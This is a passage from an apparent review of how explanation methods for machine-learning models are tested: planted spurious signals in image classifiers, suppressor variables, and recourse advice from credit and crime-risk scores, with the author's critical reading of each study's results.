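They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

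They then computed heatmaps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. Three measures compare heatmaps by visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Under the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

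- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and an image with the signal, and compares the heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the signal, and compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model. High values are bad, because nothing in the heatmap would then alert someone who doesn't know about the signal.
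- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on an image with the signal. High values are bad here too, because a normal model then looks as if it relied on the signal.

For the hand radiographs, the results were:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
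| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods found the tag reasonably well, but none found the blur. The known-signal values for the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 on knee images and from 0.71 to 0.88 on dog images. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

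But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag did not show whether the model relied on it. On the dog images, the gradient heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal heatmap of 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal models.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown signal, but by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the heatmaps of spurious and normal models looked rather different. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, so without that comparison the values are not evidence for or against a method. An engineer given only one model would also have no normal version to compare it with.

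Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other explanation methods. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it struggled with the blur. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged image, it ranked more tagged training images at the top when the model depended on the tag than when it didn't. Both methods therefore require the user to choose the right concept or image. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments didn't remove this requirement, since it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

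### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a problem

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can investigate with a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the tag, for the class that the tag is thought to indicate. But the engineer could also add tags to untagged images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish the reliance in the first place, and it works for blur as well as for tags. Heatmaps are therefore least needed for confirming a suspicion, and would be far more valuable to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

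To see whether people could discover an unknown signal, Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 participants a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they would be to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one kind of explanation. The median ratings were:

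| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. With a warning, only the group that saw concept activation did.

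The explanations were of some use. Participants who had no warning rated the spurious model one point lower if they saw any explanation, and heatmaps and concept activation did not also lower their ratings of the normal model. But the lower rating was still a median of 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital or a lender would be unlikely to withdraw a model because its reviewers were undecided. Specialists might do better, since only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

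### Information that people cannot see

In a reply soon afterwards, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the three measures are too hard to interpret to support a negative conclusion. In their test, artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps.

Their own test replaces the human user with a classifier. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted signal and 100 that didn't, and computed explanations for all of them. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 50% is no better than guessing. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted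 signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier did better than chance even on images that lacked the signal and were not in the planted class. With heatmaps of the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on these images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps that would identify the model.

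This is consistent with the 200-person study, because Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations contain traces of a planted signal, while Adebayo and colleagues show that people don't notice them. The classifier also had an advantage that no auditor of a single model has, since it was trained on 70 models with exactly that signal. Whoever trained it had to know the signal already, and could have tested for it directly. A detector that learned from many planted signals and then recognised a new kind would be useful, but Cardozo and colleagues didn't test this.

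### Signals that a model cannot avoid using

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark in which dogs and birds each had their own type of background and attributions were supposed to fall on the background alone. They found that a model could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, from the backgrounds alone or from both, so an attribution to the animal might have been correct. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which reported that some methods are more prone than others to highlight features that don't matter. In that benchmark, a model that classifies backgrounds is expected to use any foreground object that goes with the label, but it could do well without the object.

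They solved this by removing the original link between image and label. They took photographs of similar bird species, replaced the labels with coin flips, and then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or shifting its colours. Nothing else in the images could predict the new labels, so a model with high accuracy must have been using the alteration. Of 100 models trained this way, 70 were more than 95% accurate.

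Nearly all of the attribution should then fall on the altered region, or on the same region in unaltered images, where the absence of an alteration informs the model. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random heatmap would have placed 40%. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the region when the watermark's absence mattered. Attribution can likewise miss the reason a lender refused an applicant if the reason was something missing from their file.

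Zhou and colleagues also let the labels keep part of their original meaning, so that a label stayed correct with probability $r$. The Shapley value still sets a minimum for the alteration's share of the credit. Suppose the model is always right, and count accuracy above the 50% that guessing achieves. If the alteration comes first, it adds 0.5. If it comes second, it adds at least $1 - r$, because the rest of the image alone gives an accuracy of at most $r$. The average of the two, as a share of the total gain of 0.5, is

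$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 + 1 - r)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

With $r = 0.7$, the alteration should therefore get at least 80%. Although SHAP approximates the Shapley value, it followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. They trained a network on these reviews that was over 97% accurate. Such networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the text, and people often read these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

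Another type of model first selects a few words and then predicts from those words only. These models correctly selected almost nothing but articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, they often selected articles from the other half too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a real model, by training one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the planned method finds it. The check is easy to run, and there is little reason to trust a method that fails it.

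### Highlights without learning

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the false alarms more directly in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The models trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. Given a random dog and a random cat, they rated the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time on images like those in training, but only 79% when watermarks were equally common on both.

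The first group's heatmaps did not stand out, although they should have if heatmaps show what a model has learned. Across five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP, whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps highlighted the watermark area. Whether watermarks had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model.

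The watermark also received much less attribution when Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, so that bright pixels had low values. This may be because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, pixels with high values get large attributions even if the model isn't especially sensitive to them.

However, some of these highlights may be correct. Models trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs (85%, down from 90%), so the watermarks must have affected their output. Models from the second group, which were trained with watermarks on both animals, performed equally well with and without them. These models may still have used the watermark's pixels, because a model that recognises a watermark can subtract it to identify the animal underneath.

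### Features that only remove noise

Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it doesn't predict the outcome by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model adjusts each blood pressure reading for age.

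In the simplest case, there are two features, $a = \text{signal} + \text{noise}$ and $b = \text{noise}$, and the outcome depends only on the signal. The best model is then

$$f = a - b = \text{signal}.$$

Suppose the signal and the noise are independent, follow bell curves, and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a person with a signal of 1 and noise of 2, $a$ is 3, $b$ is 2 and the score is 1. The methods give the following numbers:

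| Method | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP (common version), or Integrated Gradients from the average | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP (version that uses links between features) | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance of each feature with the score | 1 | 0 |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such results for a more general version of the problem. The gradient, LIME, both versions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero value, and the nearest counterfactual always changes it. The suppressor can even look like the more important feature. For example, if $b$ recorded only a third of the noise, the best model would be $a - 3b$. The methods that give the suppressor a value of zero, such as the covariance, all use the training data as well as the model.

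Haufe and colleagues consider these non-zero values a serious fault. They think that people who are told a feature is important assume it is associated with the outcome, and that an explanation should not highlight a feature that isn't. A doctor might reject a good model because the explanation highlights age, and a scientist might look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease.

But the model does rely on $b$. If $b$ rises by 1 while $a$ stays the same, the score falls by 1. An explanation that gave $b$ an attribution of zero would hide this. Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on $b$ in such an example leaves the model's output unchanged, but they mean a change in the noise, which moves $a$ and $b$ together.

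Both kinds of change can occur in lending. Suppose $a$ is an applicant's bank balance on the day of the application, and $b$ is the part of that balance due only to a recent payday. The lender subtracts $b$ because the timing of payday has nothing to do with repayment. An applicant who waits for payday raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the score stays the same. If a clerk enters the wrong payday, only $b$ changes, which changes the score.

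Whether it is wrong to highlight $b$ depends on what the reader wants to know. The highlight correctly shows that the model relies on $b$, which an applicant with the wrong payday on file needs to know, but it would be wrong to conclude that $b$ predicts repayment. As advice, the highlight is useful only to someone who can change $b$ alone, and that person would be gaming the score, because $b$ does not affect repayment. If $b$ were the applicant's sex, an auditor would need to know both that the scores are unrelated to sex across the population and that a man and a woman with the same $a$ get different scores. Haufe and colleagues therefore say that when a model gives a protected attribute a non-zero weight, one should find out what the model uses it for.

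Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had already argued that the right version of SHAP depends on what it is used for. They trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and reset each applicant's features to the average in the order SHAP ranked them. Following the common version's ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the ranking from the version that uses correlations between features. In a second experiment, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the version that uses correlations found more of the 40.

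The lending result was guaranteed, because for a linear score, the value that the common version assigns to a feature is exactly how much the score changes when that feature returns to its average. Applicants usually can't return a feature to its average, especially age, which was one of the features. Both versions would also fail Haufe and colleagues' criterion, since both give the suppressor a non-zero value.

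Judging each feature only by its own association with the outcome always gives a pure suppressor zero, but Martin and Haufe (2026) concede in *cc-Shapley* that this misses features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is the product of two independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, neither feature alone helps predict it, but together they determine it. (Their published example uses 0 and 1, for which each feature is informative on its own.) They propose a version of the Shapley value that uses a causal model. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for high blood sugar. The causal version gives breakfast zero. However, the causal version describes the disease rather than any particular model's decision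 function, and it requires causal knowledge that lenders usually lack.

### What counts as the right answer

Anyone who builds a benchmark with a known correct answer has to decide whether features that the model uses to cancel noise count as correct. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method that takes an explanation such as LIME's and replaces its weights with each feature's covariance with the explained score among nearby training examples. The method did best on a benchmark of simple shapes hidden in noise, where only the shapes' pixels count as correct. This scoring penalizes a method for highlighting background pixels even when the model uses them to cancel noise.

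Other benchmarks define the correct attribution by what the model computes. *XAI-Units* (2025) builds models from known formulas and calculates the correct attributions relative to a baseline, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance by intervening on the input. For the model $a - b$ and the person in the table, the correct value for $b$ would be non-zero under a benchmark of this sort and zero under the benchmark of shapes. A method's rank therefore depends partly on which definition the designers chose. The definitions based on the model are the relevant ones for testing what a model relies on.

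Even with the definition fixed, there may be no single best attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested methods on tables of data like those that lenders use and found that none was best under all conditions. It warns against choosing a method by reputation when people will use the explanations to contest decisions, and suggests that software show users how accurate each method has been.

### From planted signals to natural ones

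A planted signal is usually an easy case because it is strong, confined to one place and separate from everything else that predicts the label. Adebayo and colleagues also excluded partial reliance by keeping only models with a spurious score above 0.85 or below 0.1. Dependences a model learns by itself may be weaker, spread over many features and mixed with legitimate evidence. For example, a credit model might rely slightly on postcode, mostly in combination with income. No region of the input could then serve as the correct answer, and experiments with watermarks do not show whether an explanation would reveal such a dependence.

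Failures on planted signals are therefore more informative than successes. If a method misses the only feature a model could have used, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Finding a hospital tag shows only that a method can find similar signals. Haufe and colleagues likewise argue that such benchmarks are good for exposing faults but can only partly validate a method, because no set of artificial cases covers everything that occurs in real data.

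Natural signals could still be easier to find in some ways. Blur is hard to see in a heatmap whether or not it was planted, and a model that learned from random labels may behave differently from one that learned a real task. But Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks with no planted signal, and attributions did little better than guessing, so the failures are not confined to artificial signals.

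All these experiments also assume that whoever trained the model wants the explanation to show what the model relies on, but an owner can build a model whose explanations hide this.

Most of these tests also don't check the sign of an attribution, which limits their use for finding out what a model rewards. Zhou and colleagues and Clark and colleagues both take absolute values, so a heatmap passes if it highlights the right place, even if it doesn't show which direction of change the model rewards there.

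## Tests on credit and crime-risk scores

A person who wants a better score needs to know which change to make and whether it will be enough. Researchers have tested such advice on credit and criminal-justice data by simulating people who follow it, then running the model again. The new score shows whether the advice worked, so researchers don't need to plant an answer. However, the results depend heavily on what they assume people can change.

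### Crime-risk scores

Some US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to detain an arrested person before trial. Shavit and Moses studied such a score by training their own random forest on data that the news organisation ProPublica had published about COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. They did not test COMPAS itself. Their model predicted whether a person would be rearrested for a violent crime within two years, and they grouped its outputs into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. They trained one version with race and gender and another without. Both used age, because every model they trained without it was highly inaccurate.

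A simulated person could make one change at a time. They could change the type of crime they were charged with, raise or lower its degree, or add or remove one earlier contact with the justice system, such as a conviction. Shavit and Moses started from 1,000 cases with medium or high scores and compared random advice, greedy advice and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by trying many random sequences of future actions and concentrating on the promising ones. Tree search lowered the scores at least as much as greedy advice in every setting. Shavit and Moses also used trial and error to train a neural network to give advice, but it usually did worse than greedy advice.

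People could lower their scores further, on average, when the model left out race and gender. Without those two fixed features, the model relied more on features that the simulation allowed people to change. Black men gained the most, while white men and Black women gained less. Shavit and Moses present this result as a counterpoint to the common objection that a model without race can still discriminate through features correlated with it. Both points can hold, since a model can respond more to a person's record and still score that record unfairly.

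However, an arrested person can't delete past convictions or choose a different charge. The experiment therefore shows that the second model depended more on charges and records, but not that a Black man awaiting trial could do more to change his score. The incentive matters more before an arrest, when a person can still avoid adding to their record.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, use the same impossible change for a more suitable purpose, which is to check whether a model would still predict that someone will reoffend if that person's record were clean. Their motivating case is a risk score developed by the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission. The score predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his history. Periodic outside audits missed this, even though the score was simple and open to expert scrutiny.

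They trained models on 29,400 defendants from New York State to predict rearrest within three years of release. The test allowed prior arrests to fall towards zero and participation in programmes to rise, while age and details of the sentence stayed fixed. It also kept the record consistent, so that a person with no prior arrests had no prior felonies either. There were too many combinations to list, so the test drew them at random. If a share $\tau$ or more of the permitted combinations changed the prediction, the chance that $n$ random ones would all fail to change it is at most

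$$(1 - \tau)^n.$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, this falls below 5% at $n = 299$. A prediction that stays the same across 299 random draws is therefore very likely to stay the same under at least 99% of the permitted changes, although a rare change might still alter it.

The test flagged 5,084 defendants whose predictions were fixed in this sense. Cheon and colleagues describe them as 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. To find the cause, they let one fixed feature vary at a time. Most of the fixed predictions became changeable when age at release or a marker for drug abuse could vary, so the model was relying on those features even where a clean record should have counted. They suggest removing such features, but this could make predictions less accurate if other models depend on age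 as much as the ones Shavit and Moses trained.

### The FICO score estimator

For credit, Shavit and Moses used a public website run by the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the most widely used US credit scores. The site estimates a person's score from their answers to ten multiple-choice questions. The researchers queried it with 6 million sets of answers and built a copy that gives any new set the score of the nearest one they had queried.

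They then wrote two models of what a person can do. In the simple one, an action moves the answer to any one question up or down a step. The realistic one tracks cash, debt, the age of each credit card, the last missed payment and whether the person has declared bankruptcy. Each month the person picks one of 11 actions, such as opening a card and making the minimum payment on the others. Unpaid debt gathers interest. Bankruptcy removes debt but affects the score, and it can't be undone. With only 11 actions, a program could search every possible sequence.

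The first test household had average US finances and no debt. Greedy advice was to pay every bill in full and sometimes to open one card early. It never recommended a second card, because a new card lowers the score at first. The planner gave similar advice when little time remained. With more time, it recommended opening several cards at the start despite the initial drop, because the larger credit limit led to a higher score later. Even the fixed rule of paying in full and never opening or closing a card beat greedy advice on average. Greedy advice sometimes led the household to take the penalty for a new card without opening enough cards to benefit much from the higher limit.

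The second household had the same average finances but a sudden debt of \$10,000. The greedy advice was to miss a payment, since the debt did not immediately hurt the score much. Interest then forced the household into bankruptcy in the second month. A planner with only one month left also recommended missing the payment. With more than one month left, it recommended declaring bankruptcy at once so the household could start rebuilding its credit sooner.

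Shavit and Moses also examined the simple model's recommendations for these households. The debt-free household's recommendation was to have more cards while keeping the number of recent credit inquiries and the opening date of its newest card the same. This would raise the score, but opening a card changes both of those answers. The indebted household's recommendation was to have less credit card debt. Shavit and Moses call this advice "correct but useless", because having less debt is a result and not an action. Both models of action used the same copied score, so the difference in advice came entirely from the assumptions about what people can do.

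The realistic model is also invented, and its advice should not be taken as financial guidance. In the simulation, a household with average income could not escape a \$10,000 debt, whereas many real households could. The planner optimized only the final score, so it did not account for the other effects of bankruptcy on a person's life. The household figures date from 2018 and 2019, and the website gives only an estimate of the score that lenders see. The copy of the website is also approximate. With five possible answers per question, there would be nearly 10 million combinations, more than the number of queries. The experiment does show that greedy advice can fail on a score close to one in real use, not only on the constructed examples in the proofs.

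### How hard it is to reverse a refusal

Most later tests ask whether a refused applicant can get approval at all. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, studied linear models, for which software can quickly find the easiest permitted change or prove that none exists. They measured the difficulty of a change $a$ by

$$\text{cost}(a) = \max_j \bigl| Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j) \bigr|,$$

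where $Q_j(v)$ is the share of the population whose value for feature $j$ is at most $v$. Moving from the median income to the 70th percentile costs 0.2. Changing three features by 20 percentiles each also costs 0.2, so this measure doesn't reflect how many things a person has to do.

The first experiment used data on 30,000 credit card customers. Ustun and colleagues trained several logistic regressions that differed only in a penalty on the weights. A higher penalty makes the model use fewer features, and here it had little effect on accuracy. Every refused person had recourse when the penalty was low, but some had none when it was high, and the median cost of recourse for the others rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which no later action can change. A lender could replace it with a record of recent defaults.

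The software can also list several options for one person. One refused customer could get approval by raising the latest payment from \$0 to \$790, or to only \$515 if the customer also had two months with a zero balance instead of one. Such a list is more useful than a single counterfactual, but it doesn't include every feature in the model. Ustun and colleagues warn that a person could follow the advice and still be refused after changing something that wasn't on the list.

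In a second experiment, they trained one model on a sample of 112,500 borrowers and another on the same sample without anyone under 35. The exclusion imitates a problem in US credit scoring, where young adults often lack the credit history to get loans and so rarely appear in the data. Both models approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median change needed to reverse a refusal was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups.

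The changes listed for one 28-year-old under the first model include one more payment 60 to 89 days late and slightly greater use of available credit. The model weights these changes favourably, probably because several of its features measure similar things. The advice describes the model accurately, but paying late on purpose would be a very poor way to seek a loan. Linear models can therefore produce bad advice even when software searches them perfectly.

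### People with no way to get approval

The audits by Ustun and colleagues mostly limited each feature separately. Kothari and colleagues also enforced limits on combinations of features, using the reachable sets described earlier. They tested three public lending datasets, covering 5,842 people with home-equity credit lines, 1,000 German borrowers, and 120,268 people in the data from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They included only limits that nobody could dispute. The table shows the percentage of refused people who could not get approved through any permitted change.

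| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model was safest on every dataset, and equally accurate models could differ considerably in how many people they trapped. On the home-equity data, a random forest was about as accurate as a model built with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, but the forest trapped 9 percentage points more of the people it refused. A lender could therefore trap fewer people, with almost no loss of accuracy, by comparing models on this measure before choosing one.

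The figures can also vary between models of the same type. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested the same three datasets and reported the same figures as the earlier test for logistic regression and random forests. But their XGBoost model trapped 53.1% of refused people on the home-equity data, compared with 22.3% in the earlier test, most likely because they fitted the model differently. None of these numbers is a general rate for lending, so lenders need to test the exact model they plan to use.

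Kothari and colleagues then checked whether two existing programs, the method of Ustun and colleagues and DiCE, give correct answers. DiCE generates counterfactuals for any type of model. The next table divides up the people refused by the logistic regression on the home-equity data.

| What the program returned | Ustun and colleagues' method | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| A change the person could make | 44.8% | 23.2% |
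| An impossible change | 41.1% | 34.4% |
| Nothing, although a possible change existed | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Nothing, and no possible change existed | 14.1% | 21.4% |

Of the refused people, 77.8% had a possible change that would get them approved, but DiCE found one for fewer than a third of them. When it found nothing, it suggested trying different settings, so a lender couldn't tell whether the search had failed or no possible change existed. The method of Ustun and colleagues never missed a possible change. But 22.2% of refused people had no way to get approval, and the method returned nothing for only 14.1%, so it gave impossible advice to the remaining 8.1%.

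Across all datasets and models, the share of refused people who received impossible advice ranged from 2.2% to 57.7%. Some of this advice would be hard to recognize as impossible by eye. With XGBoost on the home-equity data, DiCE recommended that about 27% of people change five or more features at once.

When Kothari and colleagues required only that certain features move in one direction and take whole values, about 99% of the people refused by the logistic regression appeared to have recourse. They found the 22.2% without recourse only after adding limits on combinations of features. The comparison is a little unfair to the method of Ustun and colleagues, whose users can add some rules about combinations themselves. But it casts doubt on any audit that reports recourse for everyone after checking features one by one, including the first experiment on credit card customers.

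### Features picked by SHAP and LIME

Many lenders explain refusals by naming the features with the largest attributions. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun tested how often the applicant could get approval by changing one of the named features. For each feature $j$, they computed a responsiveness score,

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') = \text{approve}\bigr), \qquad x' \text{ drawn at random from } R_j(x),$$

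where $R_j(x)$ contains every point the person can reach by deliberately changing feature $j$, including any side effects on other features. Suppose an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. If the lender would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, the score for the number of loans is 2/3. If adding a guarantor is always enough, the score for that feature is 1. Age gets 0, because the applicant can't change it.

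Each explanation named the top four features according to LIME or SHAP, because US regulators recommend four for refusal letters. For logistic regression on the home-equity data, all four features had a responsiveness score of zero in 92.7% of LIME and 77.3% of SHAP explanations.

These figures make the methods look worse than they are, because for 59% of refused people, no single feature could have been enough. Of these, 22.2% of all refused people had no recourse, and 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. The fairer comparison is with the people for whom one feature was enough:

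| Dataset (logistic regression) | One feature was enough | LIME named such a feature | SHAP named such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |

All percentages are shares of refused people. On the home-equity data, SHAP named a useful feature for just over half of the refused people it could have helped, and LIME for fewer than one in five. On the German data, SHAP helped none of them. Only 9 of the 36 features there can change, and SHAP has no information about which ones.

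Lenders could remove unchangeable features from the list. Doing so raised SHAP's success rate from zero to 34.9% on the German data and from 22.7% to 29.7% on the home-equity data. The modest gain on the home-equity data suggests that unchangeable features are only part of the problem. A changeable feature can have a large attribution even if no change to it would get the applicant over the threshold.

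The test is strict because it counts a feature as responsive only if changing that feature alone can be enough to change the model's decision. A feature that must be changed together with another scores zero, although naming it might help. Explanations built from the responsiveness scores always named useful features, but this follows from how the researchers constructed them. The score also treats every permitted change as equally likely, so it is a poor measure of effort. A feature with only one successful value in a hundred can be a good choice if the applicant knows which value to aim for.

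Knowing which feature to change isn't always enough to get approved. In a second test on the Give Me Some Credit data, Cheon and colleagues this time kept amounts such as income as continuous numbers, and looked at 23,459 people refused by an XGBoost model. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, refuse them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. If told only that their credit use was too high, they could cut it to 55% and be refused again. Another applicant, who earned \$4,100 a month, could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least \$581.

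Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations named even one feature that met three conditions: changing it could bring approval, the change kept working beyond some threshold, and the change had to be in the direction most people would expect. No explanation named only features that met all three. These failures are partly due to the model, since a lender could train one that never rewards a lower income. But the applicant could not learn from an attribution whether the lender had done so.

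### Personal limits

The limits so far apply to everyone, but real applicants also have limits of their own, such as caring responsibilities that prevent them from working longer hours. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated such limits in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, using artificial loan data modelled on the German dataset. Four features could change: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. The researchers randomly removed some of these options for each person.

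The tests compared a neural network trained to give quick recommendations with an exact search that used the true causal equations. The exact search returned a result only if the person's new profile was at least as common as the old one. The neural network tended to recommend common profiles but could also recommend less common ones.

| Features each person could change | Exact search succeeded | Neural network succeeded | Neural network's results that were plausible |
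|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The neural network increasingly sent people towards unusual profiles, which makes its high success rate less reassuring. The exact search did better when Budde and colleagues dropped the plausibility requirement, but it still failed more often as the options shrank. On the Give Me Some Credit data, where the true equations are unknown, the neural network's success rate fell from 88% with all four changeable features to 75% with a random selection of them.

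The average cost of successful recommendations rose only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.077 for the exact search. This average leaves out everyone for whom the search failed, so a lender who monitored only the cost of the advice it gave would miss most of the harm.

Asking people to rank their options did less damage than removing options, but it did not always prevent unwelcome advice. With one way of turning rankings into costs, the exact search still recommended a person's least preferred kind of change in 44% of cases, down from 61% when it ignored preferences. A person who cannot make that change cannot use the advice, so Budde and colleagues recommend asking separately which changes are impossible and which are only unpleasant.

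These tests show that a system that seems to help nearly everyone can quickly stop doing so. Because they used random limits and preferences, they can't be used to estimate how many real applicants lack a workable option.

### Whether fair decisions bring fair recourse

A lender can approve two groups at the same rate even though refused applicants in one group are much further below the threshold and would have to change more to be approved. Leaving a protected feature out of the model doesn't solve this. In their third experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained a model on German credit data without gender, and found that men and women with the same real outcome and similar predicted risk could still differ in how hard it was to make the changes needed for approval.

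Differences in which features people can change can alone create a gap between groups. Budde and colleagues added a race label at random to their artificial loan data, so it was unrelated to income, repayment or anything else in the file. They then made race affect which features a person was likely to be able to change. The groups differed in how much effort their recommendations required and how plausible they were, but an audit that assumed the same limits for everyone would have found no difference.

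Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, looked for such gaps in 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. The men and women had almost identical repayment rates and credit scores, but the men had higher incomes and larger loans. Fang and colleagues trained logistic regressions to satisfy three common fairness criteria, including equal approval rates, and measured how far each refused person was from approval. They report that refused women were further from approval than refused men under all three.

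The evidence for this gap is weaker than the study's wording suggests. With equal approval rates, the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions averaged 0.125 over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.093. The runs varied a lot, and two finite samples differ somewhat even when the groups are the same. All 9,195 people in the study had also received their mortgages, and "refused" means that the new model would have turned them down.

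Fang and colleagues then added a penalty for unequal effort during training. This cut the average gap by more than half and had little effect on accuracy. A version that accounted for causal links between features cut the gap by more than 90%, but it was less accurate and led to larger expected losses for the lender.

The gap can shrink without anyone needing less effort. Suppose two refused women each need 6 units of effort and two refused men each need 4. If the lender also refuses a third woman who falls just short of the threshold, the women's average drops to about 4 and the gap disappears, even though nobody is better off and one more woman has lost her loan. Fang and colleagues think their penalised model may have become stricter with borderline applicants, since the lender's revenue fell. Auditors who measure effort should therefore also check who gets refused.

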